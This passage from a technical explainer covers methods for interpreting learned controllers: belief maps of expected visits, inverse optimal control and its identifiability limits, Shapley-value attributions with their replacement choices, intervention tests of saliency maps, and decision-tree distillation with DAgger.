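An engineer who knows the dynamics can resolve this by running the controller forward and reading off the offsets. For more complicated systems, the engineer can use a simulator and, if there is randomness, repeat the runs to see how often each outcome occurs. The states reached in these runs are also the ones the controller learned to expect, provided that the model matches the training conditions and the Q-function has converged. If either condition fails, the engineer still learns what will happen in the model, but not what the controller expected.

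Saved training data can fill this gap. The starting values, the settings and the recorded steps in their original order determine every update to a Q-table. An engineer who has all of these could repeat the training exactly and keep track of the expected states the second time.

The argument also doesn't rule out explanations based on something other than Q-values. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) estimate a controller's aims just by watching it, without access to the controller itself or its reward. An observer describes the situations in readable terms, counts which actions the controller takes in each and where they lead, and tests possible goals against these counts. But the counts include only what happened, so they cannot show an outcome that the controller wrongly expected.

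### Tracking expected visits during training

The remedy of Yau and colleagues is to learn the expected states together with the Q-values. For every state x and action u, they keep a table H(x, u), which they call a belief map. It has an entry for each pair of state and action, holding the expected number of future visits to that pair, with later visits discounted. Whenever Q-learning updates Q(x, u), the software also updates the map:

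H(x, u) ← H(x, u) + α[1(x, u) + γH(x_next, u\*) - H(x, u)].

Here α is the step size, γ is the discount factor, and u\* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. The term 1(x, u) is a table with a 1 for the current state-action pair and zeros elsewhere. The update is the same as in Q-learning, except that this table, which records the visit, replaces the reward.

In the small chain, the finished map for action 0 in the start state contains one visit to that state-action pair and one to action 0 in state 1. The map for action 1 in the start state contains one visit to its own pair and one to action 1 in state 2. Both actions have a Q-value of 2, but their maps differ.

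The maps also add up to the Q-values. Let R be the table of rewards for all pairs, and let H·R mean that each number of visits is multiplied by the reward for that pair and the results are added. If all the Q-values and maps start at zero, then H·R = Q holds at the start. Suppose it holds before an update. Afterwards,

H_new(x, u)·R = (1 - α)H(x, u)·R + α[1(x, u)·R + γH(x_next, u\*)·R]

= (1 - α)Q(x, u) + α[reward + γQ(x_next, u\*)],

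which is exactly the new Q-value. It therefore holds throughout training. The proof requires the reward to depend only on the state and action, so Yau and colleagues added states such as "stuck and won" to their blackjack game.

A map is informative because it comes from the same records and updates as the Q-values, including any gaps in those records. A correct total would not be enough, since many different maps give the same total. Storing the maps takes much more memory than storing the Q-values. In Taxi, a grid world in which a car picks up and delivers a passenger, 500 states and 6 actions require 3,000 Q-values but 9 million map entries.

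The guarantee does not hold for neural networks, because their random starting values break the equation and the network for the maps learns separately from the network for the Q-values. Yau and colleagues found that the neural maps for Taxi were fuzzier than the tables but showed similar intentions. They warn that a wrong map could lead people to blame the wrong party after an accident.

### Learned expectations and simulated futures

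Yau and colleagues compared belief maps with simulations in blackjack, where a player draws cards to get close to 21 but loses, or goes bust, by exceeding it. They trained one controller well and another on a small, fixed set of records. For a player with 7 points against a dealer showing 5, the poorly trained controller's map contained too many visits to the bust state after drawing a card, which explains why that controller tends to stop drawing early. A simulation deals cards with the correct probabilities, so it shows how the controller's games will go but not that the controller overestimates the risk of going bust.

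A small set of records can have this effect by chance. With 14 points and no ace, the chance of going bust on the next card is 6/13, or about 46%. If the records contain ten such draws and seven went bust, the controller will learn to expect a bust rate of about 70%.

A difference between the map and the simulation doesn't always indicate a mistake. In Cartpole, where a moving cart balances a pole, the simulation repeats exactly from the same starting state, but the map is spread over many states. Yau and colleagues think this is because the controller receives only a rounded version of the state. Different real situations can produce the same rounded version, so the controller's uncertainty is reasonable.

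For the wet-road controller, a map from training would show offsets of about 1, 0.70 and 0.49 m, while a simulation of the dry road gives 1, 0.41 and 0.17 m. The map shows that the controller steers so strongly because it learned that steering has little effect. The simulation shows where the vehicle will go, which an operator needs to know when deciding whether to intervene.

To find the cause of a crash, an investigator needs to know both what the controller expected and what a good simulation predicts. If the controller expected a safe outcome but the simulation predicts a crash, what the controller learned doesn't fit the present conditions, and new training data may help. If the controller expected a crash too, either no action could have prevented it or the reward made crashing the better choice, and more data of the same kind won't fix either problem.

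## Recovering the cost a controller acts as if it minimises

Engineers often have only logs of what the controller did, without its Q-function or reward terms. Inverse optimal control searches for a cost that the logged actions would minimise. Machine-learning researchers call the same idea inverse reinforcement learning and usually describe it as recovering a reward.

For the lane vehicle, this takes a few lines of algebra. The gain formula K = P/(r + P) gives P = rK/(1 - K), and the Riccati equation reduces to s = KP. Therefore

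s/r = K²/(1 - K).

A gain of 0.5 gives s/r = 1/2, so the vehicle acts as if it weighted steering effort twice as heavily as offset. The weights on offset and steering effort could be 1 and 2 or 10 and 20, because multiplying every cost by 10 doesn't change which action has the lowest cost.

### From trajectories to weights

For larger systems, the method of Porcari and colleagues has three steps:

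1. Record closed-loop trajectories from many starting states near one operating point.
2. Fit A and B to the records, unless the engineer already knows them.
3. Search for the S and R whose optimal controller, started from the same states, comes closest to the recorded trajectories.

The third step is an optimisation problem. Let z(k) be the recorded state at step k of N, and x(k) the state that the candidate weights predict. The aim is to minimise the sum of |z(k) - x(k)|² over all steps and trajectories, subject to

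x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), with x(1) equal to the recorded starting state,

u(k) = -R⁻¹B'λ(k+1),

λ(k) = A'λ(k+1) + Sx(k), with λ(N) = 0.

The vector λ(k) is half the gradient of the remaining cost with respect to the state. The second line sets each action at the point where slightly more effort would add as much cost now as it removes later. The third line computes λ backwards from the last step, and λ(N) = 0 means that the final state adds no cost.

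This problem isn't convex in general, because the third line multiplies the unknown S by the unknown x, although Porcari and colleagues call it convex. A solver may therefore miss the best answer, so running it from several starting guesses is safer.

Errors in the fitted dynamics cause errors in the recovered weights. The values a = 1.25 and b = 1.5 fit the lane vehicle's undisturbed log as well as the true values do, and with them a gain of 0.5 gives s/r = 1/4. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) studies the conditions under which closed-loop trajectories determine both the dynamics and the cost, and how the recovery worsens as those conditions weaken.

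### Different costs, same actions

With two state components and one action, the gain consists of two numbers. These can't determine S, which has three independent entries even after the engineer fixes R at 1 to settle the scale. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) proves the general limit for controllers that plan a fixed number of steps ahead. With n state components, m actions and a purely quadratic cost, an engineer can recover at most mn unknown weights, however long the log.

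An example from Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, shows where the freedom comes from. Read it as a vehicle with position p and speed v, where p_next = p + v and v_next = v + u. The costs

p² + u² and p² + pv + 0.5v² + u²

lead to exactly the same controller. One penalises only position and effort, while the other also seems to penalise speed and its combination with position. The extra part, pv + 0.5v², is half the amount by which p² changes in the next step. Over a whole drive that ends at p = 0, these changes add up to minus the starting value of p², which no action can influence.

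Reinforcement learning researchers call this trick potential shaping. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that it is one of only two ways rewards can differ without changing a Boltzmann-rational policy, which is more likely to pick better actions but doesn't always pick the best one. The other way is to move reward between possible next states while keeping the expected reward the same. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that more data doesn't help to tell such rewards apart.

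If the cost may also contain products of state and action, every stabilising linear controller is optimal for infinitely many quadratic costs, as Zanon and Bemporad (2020) prove in *Constrained Controller and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality*. For example, a lane controller with a gain of 1.2 overshoots the centre line at every step. The formula above gives a negative s/r, so no sensible pair of weights explains this controller, but the cost 2.88x² + 2.8xu + u² does. Finding a cost that fits a controller is therefore little evidence that the controller is optimising anything.

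The original controller, u = -0.5x, is also optimal for the cost (u + 0.5x)², which penalises any departure from the controller's own rule. This cost fits the controller's behaviour perfectly but doesn't explain it. Retraining the controller on the wet road would distinguish this cost from x² + 2u², because the gain would become 0.59 under x² + 2u² but stay at 0.5 under (u + 0.5x)².

Porcari and colleagues nevertheless state that a given closed loop determines S uniquely. They rely on a theorem from *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Zhang, Umenberger and Hu, 2018). The theorem sets R to the identity, omits any penalty on the final state and assumes that the task ends after a known number of steps. Under these conditions, the best gain changes as the end approaches, and those changes provide the extra information needed to determine S uniquely. This information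 is not available from a trained controller that applies the same linear rule at every step.

### Two experiments with known weights

Porcari and colleagues tested their method on model predictive controllers, which plan a fixed number of steps ahead, carry out only the first action and then plan again. The designer's weights are known, so they serve as ground truth for the method's results.

The first system has two state components and two actions. The designer's weights were 0.3 and 0.1 on the states and 1 on each action. For each of two planning horizons, the researchers recorded 30 trajectories of 30 steps with slightly noisy measurements:

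| Horizon | Recovered S | Recovered R (diagonal) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | [0.265, 0.015; 0.015, 0.112] | 0.988, 1.012 |
| 5 steps | [0.014, -0.02; -0.02, 0.041] | 1.06, 0.949 |

When the controller plans ten steps ahead, the recovered weights are close to those the designer set. With five steps, the recovered state weights are nearly zero, and the second state appears to matter three times as much as the first instead of a third as much. These weights still reproduce the five-step controller's trajectories better than the designer's weights do, because the fit assumes a planner that looks ahead to the end of the recording.

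The same effect occurs with the lane vehicle, where a short planning horizon looks like a low weight on the offset. A controller that has the designer's weights but plans only one correction ahead has a gain of 1/3. Someone who assumes an unlimited horizon would infer from this gain that s/r is 1/6 instead of 1/2. The inferred ratio rises to 0.38 if the controller plans two corrections ahead and 0.47 if it plans three.

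Porcari and colleagues' system makes this worse because it is unstable, and without control its state grows by about 22% per step. A far-sighted controller has to stop that growth however small S is. From the published matrices, one can calculate that the five-step controller shrinks a patch of states to at least 70% of its area at each step, while any far-sighted controller with a cost of this form shrinks it to at most 67%. So no choice of weights matches the five-step controller exactly, and the closest ones have S near zero.

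The second experiment used an inverted pendulum and another five-step controller, with weights of 1000 on the angle, 100 on the angular speed and 1 on effort. From 30 trajectories of 50 steps near the upright position, with the weight on effort held at 1, the method recovered

S = [11.67, 18.18; 18.18, 28.31].

The short time span helps explain the drop in the angle's weight from 1000 to 11.67. Five steps of 0.02 seconds cover a tenth of a second, and the angle hardly changes in that time whatever the controller does, so the weight has little influence on the choice of action.

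This matrix is almost singular, so it corresponds to a cost of about 28.3(speed + 0.64 × angle)², which penalises a single combination of angle and speed. A pendulum that leans by 0.1 radians and moves back towards upright at 0.064 radians per second is penalised only for effort. Porcari and colleagues conclude that the controller takes account of interactions between angle and speed, although the designer's cost had no such term. As evidence, they report that a fit without off-diagonal terms, which gave weights of 63.9 and 49.0, matched the trajectories less well.

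The off-diagonal terms probably reflect the freedom in the fit rather than a real coupling. The next angle is the present angle plus 0.02 times the speed, so the method from Zhang and Ringh's example applies. Subtracting 909 times the change in the squared angle removes the off-diagonal terms and leaves weights of 11.67 and 27.95. With an unlimited horizon, these weights give the same gain as the original matrix.

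The uncoupled fit did worse because coupling helps the fitted gain stay closer to the controller's, which is constant near upright because the controller always looks five steps ahead. The fit assumes that nothing matters after step 50, so its gains fall towards the end of the recording. In a linear model of the upright pendulum, the coupled matrix gives an angle gain that starts about 3% below its long-run value and is 7% below it halfway through. With the uncoupled weights of 11.67 and 27.95, the gain starts 18% too low and is a third too low halfway through. In the same model, the five-step controller's gain is also optimal, over an unlimited horizon, for an uncoupled cost with a weight of about 100 on speed and 18 on angle (or 43 on angle if the controller also penalises the last state in its plan).

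Near the horizontal position, the method recovered the weight matrix [12.95, 12.41; 12.41, 19.18]. Porcari and colleagues describe the weights as larger at upright and take this as a sign that the controller penalises effort less there. However, only the speed weight is larger at upright, and the angle weight is slightly smaller. The designer's weights were the same in both positions, so any difference comes from the pendulum's dynamics, the short horizon and the fit.

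### Trained controllers

A predictive controller solves its planning problem almost exactly, but training may stop before a learned controller is optimal. For the lane vehicle, inverse optimal control would give s/r = 0.9 from the gain after the first round of Q-learning (0.6) and s/r = 0.52 from the gain after the second (0.506), although the cost used in training was the same throughout. The experiments of Porcari and colleagues can't show how large such errors are in practice, because the controllers they explained were not trained.

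Research on trained models comes closer, but most of it is from other fields. In *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning Models via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2022) recovered a reward from a text summariser they had trained by reinforcement learning. They then trained a fresh copy of the network on that reward. On a measure of word overlap with human-written summaries, the original scored 42.8 and the copy 14.2. Either the recovered reward missed most of what made the original good, or the second training failed. Either way, the result only weakly supports explaining the original by that reward.

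*IR³* (2026) recovers a reward for language models by training a network to distinguish the answers of a model trained with human feedback from those of its predecessor. It acknowledges that several rewards can produce the same behavior. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) use a language model to write the reward as program code, which an engineer can read and run. They tested the method on expert trajectories from tasks that included controlling simulated robots, and training on the recovered code produced strong controllers. The code is therefore a usable reward for these tasks, but a different reward could have produced the same expert behavior.

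The direct test of a recovered cost would be to train a vehicle controller with known cost weights, recover the weights from its logs, and then change the dynamics and retrain. If the recovered cost is right, it should predict how the new controller behaves.

### Priorities and beliefs

The wet-road controller shows how serious the objection of Perrusquía and colleagues to recovered rewards can be. An engineer who records its gain of 0.593 on a dry road and correctly fits a = b = 1 will calculate s/r = 0.86, and would conclude that the controller puts more weight on staying centred than its designer wanted. In fact the controller learned with s/r = 1/2, and its only error is in its model of the steering. Inverse optimal control makes no allowance for such an error, so the error's effect on the gain appears in the recovered cost as a stronger preference for staying centred.

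The ratio of 0.86 still accurately describes how the vehicle drives on the dry road, because the vehicle steers as hard as a correctly trained controller with that ratio would. For someone deciding whether the ride will be comfortable or the steering motor will wear out, these effective priorities may matter more than how the controller came to have them. A cost can also be a much shorter description of behavior than the controller itself, an advantage that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to early work on the subject.

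A cost can also be useful for prediction when it isn't unique. Jin and colleagues recorded eight state-action pairs from a controller that planned ten steps ahead and inferred its three state weights, although such data can determine only two. The inferred weights were inaccurate, but the researchers used them to predict what the controller would do in 1,000 new states if it planned only four or two steps ahead. The mean errors were 0.16 and 0.38, compared with 0.70 and 1.86 for a linear rule fitted directly to the actions. A fit that treated the record as one long plan, as Porcari and colleagues' method does, had errors of 0.33 and 0.79 and couldn't exactly reproduce even the eight recorded actions.

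That advantage depends on knowing the dynamics the controller plans with. An engineer who used the recovered weight of 0.86 to predict the result of retraining the wet-road controller on the dry road would expect the gain to stay at 0.593, but it would fall to 0.5. If the designer's weights are on file, the gap between the designer's 0.5 and the recovered 0.86 is a useful warning. The engineer needs the training records or the Q-function to find out whether the gap comes from wrong dynamics or unfinished training.

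## Attributing an action to the controller's inputs

A recovered cost function describes behavior across many states, but it doesn't show which sensor reading led to a particular command. Attribution methods score each input's influence on that command.

The simplest method uses the gradient, which is how fast the command changes as one input changes. For the lane vehicle, the gradient is -0.5 m of correction per metre of offset. When the input is an image, the method calculates a gradient for every pixel and displays them as a heat map called a saliency map. Perturbation methods make larger changes to the input, such as blurring a patch of the image or painting over an object, and measure how much the command changes.

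Gradients are misleading where the output has levelled off. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Nabil and Song, 2020) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output isn't 0. The lane vehicle's steering limit of 0.3 m likewise makes the gradient zero at an offset of 1 m. The integrated gradients method avoids this problem by averaging the gradient along the path from a reference input to the actual one. If the reference is the centre line, the gradient is -0.5 for the first 0.6 m and zero for the other 0.4 m. The average is -0.3, and multiplying it by the offset of 1 m gives the whole command of -0.3 m.

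Changing one input at a time fails when inputs are redundant. Suppose a drone brakes if either of two distance sensors detects an obstacle, and both do. Blanking either sensor alone doesn't stop the drone from braking, so a perturbation map would mark both sensors as unimportant.

### Shapley values

Shapley values handle backup inputs by trying every combination. Let v(C) be the command one would expect given only the inputs in a set C. With n inputs in total, the credit for input i is

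φ_i = Σ [|C|! (n - |C| - 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) - v(C)],

where the sum runs over every set C that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of inputs in C. The weights have a simple meaning. Reveal the inputs one by one in a random order, note how much the expected command changes when input i appears, and average over all orders. For the drone, whichever sensor comes first accounts for the whole decision to brake, so each sensor gets half the credit.

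The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced this rule in 1953 for sharing a payoff among players. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament whose three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties can pass a vote together, so each gets a third of the credit. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies these four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the difference between the actual command and the command expected with no inputs at all.
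- **Linearity:** if a controller is a weighted sum of two others, so are its credits.
- **Symmetry:** two inputs that add the same amount to every set get the same credit.
- **Nullity:** an input that adds nothing to any set gets no credit.

The proof assumes v is given, but a controller has no output when an input is missing. Defining v therefore requires choosing a replacement for the missing input, and the axioms do not specify which one to use.

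### Two sensors that always agree

Suppose the lane vehicle has two offset sensors that always read the same, and its controller uses only the first, u = -0.5x₁. Both sensors read 1 m, and the average offset in the logs is zero. A missing reading can be filled in either by drawing it from the logs independently of the other sensor, or by drawing it only from log entries that match the other sensor's known reading.

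| Known inputs | Expected command, independent replacement | Expected command, matching replacement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor 1 | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| Sensor 2 | 0 | -0.5 |
| Both | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| **Credit for sensor 1** | -0.5 | -0.25 |
| **Credit for sensor 2** | 0 | -0.25 |

The two columns differ only in the entry for sensor 2 alone. With independent replacement, sensor 1 could have read anything, and the expected command is zero. With matching replacement, sensor 1 must also have read 1 m, so the command is certain. Both columns satisfy all four axioms.

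The independent answer correctly describes the controller. If sensor 2 breaks, the commands stay the same, and if sensor 1 gets stuck at zero, the vehicle stops steering. An engineer who took the equal split as a description of the controller would expect either failure to halve the steering. The equal split describes the data, because an observer could predict the command from either reading.

This can happen even when the sensors don't agree perfectly. If their readings follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, sensor 2 still gets 40% of the credit when both read 1 m.

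Independent replacement also has a weakness, which is that it queries the controller about readings that never occur together. The controller u = 2.5x₁ - 3x₂ also commands -0.5x when both sensors read x, so training on such data gives no reason to prefer either controller. Independent replacement gives credits of 2.5 and -3, which correctly describe the formula and become important when a sensor fails, but have nothing to do with normal driving.

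Beechey and colleagues mainly use matching replacement. They argue that a controller's response to an impossible state can't be interpreted, and that neural networks tend to use every input a little, so an input with exactly zero influence is rare anyway. They leave the choice to the user, provided the user understands the assumption. Independent replacement is better for finding out what a sensor fault would do.

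The problem is acute in control because feedback creates correlations between inputs. When the lane vehicle returns to the centre line undisturbed, its offset halves at each step, so its sideways speed, measured over the last step, is always equal and opposite to its present offset. If the controller also received this speed but ignored it, matching replacement would still give the speed half the credit. Independent replacement would test the controller in situations it may never have experienced, such as being 1 m off-centre while moving outwards at 1 m per step.

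*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (Remman, Strümke and Lekkas, 2021) compares two ways of attributing actions to related inputs, using a real robot arm that had learned to move a lever. The controller received eight inputs, including three joint angles and the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever. The angles and distances are related because both depend on where the arm is. KernelSHAP replaces inputs independently, while causal SHAP has the user specify which inputs influence which. The researchers specified that the joint angles influence the distances, so causal SHAP could credit the angles with effects that pass through the distances.

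KernelSHAP and causal SHAP explained the same movements differently. While the arm was pulling the lever, KernelSHAP gave the two distances over half of the total credit for three of the four outputs. Causal SHAP generally gave more credit to the joint angles. When the arm grasped the lever, causal SHAP ranked the lever's angle lowest overall, which Remman and colleagues found curious because grasping the lever requires information about its position.

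They conclude that causal SHAP can agree better with human intuition. That makes its explanations more plausible, but the two methods also estimate different things. KernelSHAP is closer to estimating the effect of a wrong distance reading, while causal SHAP is closer to estimating the effect of the arm being somewhere else, which would change the distances too.

### Separate credit for actions, outcomes and predictions

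Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, criticised earlier studies for applying the SHAP software directly to controllers and value estimates. The software replaces each input independently, so these studies assumed that the inputs were unrelated without discussing that assumption. The paper also showed that dividing a value estimate among the inputs doesn't explain the controller's performance. In one small grid world, the best move is north from every square. The predicted total reward is 8 in the lower row and 9 in the upper one, for an average of 8.5. In the lower row, the row number therefore gets a credit of -0.5, even though hiding it wouldn't reduce the controller's reward, because the controller would go north anyway.

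In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues also object to averaging discrete actions. If a traffic-light controller picks phase 1 in some states and phase 3 in others, the average is phase 2, which it may never choose. They therefore divide the probability of each action among the controller's inputs.

Their extended 2025 framework defines v separately for behavior, outcomes and predictions. For behavior, v is the expected probability of the action given the known inputs, or the expected command for continuous actions. For outcomes, v is the total reward the controller would actually collect if it had only the known inputs in the present state and full information in every other state. For predictions, v is the expected value estimate given the known inputs.

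The road-sign example from earlier gives a different answer for each. The vehicle meets two signs, "right, 10 miles" and then "left, 2 miles". Each move costs 1 and arriving earns 10. Direction and distance get equal credit throughout:

| Junction | Behavior: credit for each input | Outcome: credit for each input | Prediction: credit for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0 | -0.25 |
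| Second | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the first junction, both turns lead to a total reward of 8, so the outcome credits are zero. At the second, the correct turn leads to a total of 9 and the wrong one, which leaves the map, leads to -1. Guessing would yield 4 on average, so the sign adds 5 to the expected total.

The behavior column also shows the drawback of matching replacement. The vehicle follows only the arrows, but the distance gets half the credit because it identifies the junction just as well. Beechey and colleagues also consider a vehicle that guesses whenever it can't see the arrow. In that case, the direction gets the full 0.5 for behavior and the distance gets nothing.

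In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, one clue received positive credit for the next guess and for the outcome, but negative credit for the prediction. The clue helped the player, but it left two possible codes where a luckier clue would have left one. In Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 grid, the highest credit for behavior and outcome went to the one open square whose number made it possible to locate the second mine.

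That Minesweeper game, with 16 inputs and about 175,000 states, is near the limit of exact calculation. The amount of computation grows with the number of states times 2ⁿ, where n is the number of inputs. The drone controller described earlier has 15 inputs, which gives 32,768 sets to evaluate, and 36 inputs would give about 69 billion. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains neural networks to estimate the credits instead. In a Mastermind game small enough to check, with 8 inputs and 53 states, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. An error just under 0.01 would still mean that credits are typically off by almost 0.1, which is a lot when dividing up a probability.

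Training also converged in games with 24 to 36 inputs, and needed about the same number of updates for each. Beechey and Şimşek note that convergence doesn't establish accuracy, which nobody can check in games of that size. They also say continuous states remain a challenge, because the method has to estimate how often the controller visits each state. The 2025 theory covers continuous actions but includes no worked example of them. So for most vehicles and drones, the full framework still mainly defines what one would like to calculate, rather than providing a practical way to calculate it.

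### Attributions for vehicles and aircraft

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, 2021) applies SHAP to a controller that sets the speed of a simulated car on a single-lane road. The controller has seven inputs: the car's speed, its previous acceleration, the current speed limit, the next two limits and the distances to them. It outputs a number between -1 (full braking) and 1 (full acceleration).

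At one point on the test drive, the controller's output was 1.0. The expected output without any inputs was 0.08. The car's speed added 0.78, its previous acceleration 0.09 and the current speed limit 1.45. Liessner and colleagues conclude that the car accelerated fully mainly because of the high limit. Their conclusion omits the effect of the four inputs about upcoming limits. The expected output and the other three contributions add up to 2.40, so these four inputs must have contributed about -1.40 together, which is almost as large as the current limit's contribution and in the opposite direction.

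They also found that the second upcoming limit and the distance to it had little influence. On this drive, a second change of limit never came within the sensor's range of 150 m, so the distance always read 150 m. The replacement values came from the same drive, so they were also 150 m and couldn't change the output. The distance would have received no credit even if the controller reacts strongly to it on other roads. The software also set the second upcoming limit equal to the first, so they are another pair of sensors that always agree.

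He et al. trained a drone controller to fly around obstacles using a depth image and six numbers, such as the drone's speed and the direction of its goal. They explained the controller's commands with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values that makes one backward pass through the network, and presented the results as images and text. They describe the explanations as useful and reasonable. But the controller reached its goal in only about 75% of training flights, and a faithful explanation of a bad decision may well look unreasonable.

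Mehmeti and colleagues used gradients to attribute the actions of their simulated aircraft to the controller's inputs. The position of the no-fly zone had the most influence in steps 150 to 200, as the aircraft passed the zone, and the target had the most after that. They interpret this as a shift in the controller's priorities from safety to reaching the goal.

This interpretation has two problems. First, the gradient is that of the highest Q-value, not of the choice of action. In the lane example, the lowest predicted cost is 2x², whose gradient is zero on the centre line. A map based on that gradient would show the offset having no influence there, although the command still changes by half a metre for each metre of offset. Second, the zone, as described, always has the same centre. The network never received any other coordinates for it, so nothing in its training determined how the Q-values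 should change if the zone moved. A large gradient for those coordinates is therefore not evidence that the network learned to keep away from the zone.

### Testing claims drawn from saliency maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps to explain learned controllers. They found 46 claims based on these maps in 11 of 90 papers. In all 46, researchers treated bright areas as what the controller was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain its behavior. Only three claims came with further experiments. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that a game-playing controller had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

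Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims on controllers for two Atari games, using versions of the games that let them move objects and change the score directly. This avoids a weakness of the maps, since blurring a patch produces an image the game could never show.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The maps were bright around a gap that the ball had opened in the wall, which fits the popular idea that the controller aims at such tunnels. If so, the bright area should follow the tunnel when it moves. Shifting the bricks to the left made the tunnel less bright, and shifting them to the right made it brighter. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The brightness therefore depended on the tunnel's position. This is good evidence against reading the map as "the controller recognises tunnels", but the experiment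 did not measure where the controller sent the ball, so the controller may still aim at some tunnels.

In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's figure. The researchers fixed the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. The controller earned less in each case, typically because it died earlier, so the score did matter, as the map suggested. But the brightness of the score hardly changed, and the correlations between changes in brightness and changes in reward were only 0.04 to 0.27. The map therefore did not show how much a wrong score would reduce the reward.

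The third claim was that enemies become brighter as they approach, which the researchers thought they had seen while watching the game. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations between distance and brightness were between -0.06 and 0.04.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses about behavior but do not explain it without other evidence. Their experiments show that an appealing interpretation of a map can be wrong, and that a few simple interventions are enough to detect the error. They tested one training method on two games, so the results don't show how often maps mislead.

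Shapley values don't prevent people from giving plausible but wrong explanations. A 2023 paper by Beechey and colleagues explained why a simulated taxi's y-coordinate contributed more to its performance than its x-coordinate. In 2025, they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two values. Their explanation had sounded reasonable because it considered only some of the combinations of inputs used to calculate a Shapley value. They now warn that Shapley values do not reveal causes and that users should test any explanation based on them.

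### Masking sensors

The usual response to this criticism is to test the attribution with an intervention. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which object is bright in the saliency map, what the controller has supposedly learned about it, and what behavior should result. For the lane vehicle, such a claim would be "Sensor 2 has half the credit, so the controller uses it to measure the offset, and the vehicle will return more slowly if sensor 2 fails." Holding the sensor's reading at zero would test this claim.

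Three controllers that all command -0.5x while the sensors agree respond very differently to this test:

| Controller | Sensor 1 stuck at zero | Sensor 2 stuck at zero |
|---|---|---|
| u = -0.5x₁ | The vehicle stays off-centre | No change |
| u = -0.25x₁ - 0.25x₂ | The offset falls by a quarter per step instead of half | Same as for sensor 1 |
| u = 2.5x₁ - 3x₂ | The offset doubles and changes sides at every step | The offset grows 3.5-fold at every step |

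Matching replacement gives both sensors a credit of -0.25 in all three cases. The claim about sensor 2 is true only of the middle controller.

In flow control, the inputs are often a few pressure sensors on a surface. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* suggests first comparing the attributions with the physics. High credit for sensors near the foot of the shock would suggest that the controller responds to the instability it should control, while high credit for sensors where the flow carries no useful information could mean that it exploits an error in the simulator. This comparison is weaker when sensor readings are correlated, because a sensor near the shock can receive credit that belongs to another. Such correlation can arise because a shock wave can affect several sensors at once.

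The paper therefore proposes silencing the sensor nearest the shock, shifting the timing of the control action relative to the shock's oscillation, or slightly changing the flow speed. These tests can show whether the controller tracks the shock or only a signal that moves with it. The paper also recommends repeating them on a more accurate simulator and eventually in experiments, because an explanation may otherwise reflect the simulator's errors. It reports no results of its own for these tests.

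It also proposes a general way to check attributions by removing sensors. Control should get worse without the sensors marked as important, but not without those marked as irrelevant. A correct attribution can fail this check when sensors back each other up. The drone's two distance sensors each get half the credit for braking, but the drone still brakes if either one is removed. Engineers would have to remove both at once to see the effect, so the check should cover groups of related sensors as well as single ones.

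## Imitating the controller with a readable model

Attribution methods explain one command at a time. To describe a controller's behavior more generally, an engineer can train a simpler model to imitate it and read that model. Researchers call the imitation a surrogate and the process distillation. The most common surrogate is a decision tree, a series of if-then tests that each compare one input with a threshold. The tests lead to a leaf, which contains the command. A small tree for the lane vehicle has one test and two leaves. It commands -0.5 if the offset is positive and +0.5 otherwise.

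### Why recorded runs are not enough

The simplest approach is to log the controller's states and commands and fit a tree to the log. Suppose the lane vehicle starts 1 m to the right of the centre line, and the log records five offsets: 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 m. The two-leaf tree with the smallest squared error commands -0.5 m at offsets above 0.75 m and -0.117 m everywhere else. On the logged states, its commands differ from the controller's by at most 13 cm. But when the tree controls the vehicle, the vehicle crosses the centre line on the sixth step and then moves another 12 cm to the left on every later step. The log contains no offsets to the left of the line, so the tree was not fitted to any commands that steer right.

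This problem, known as covariate shift, is common in imitation. Small errors lead the imitation into states that are missing from its data, where its errors may be much larger. An algorithm called DAgger avoids this by letting the imitation drive and asking the controller for the right commands:

1. Run the controller and record each state with the controller's command.
2. Fit a tree to all the records so far.
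3. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
4. Query the controller in each of these states and add its commands to the records.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the tree that performs best.

In the example, step 4 adds an offset of -0.086 m with a command of +0.043, then -0.203 m with +0.102, and so on, so the next tree has data from both sides of the line. The engineer needs a working copy of the controller to get these commands, because old logs don't contain its commands for new states.

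### Weighting mistakes by their cost

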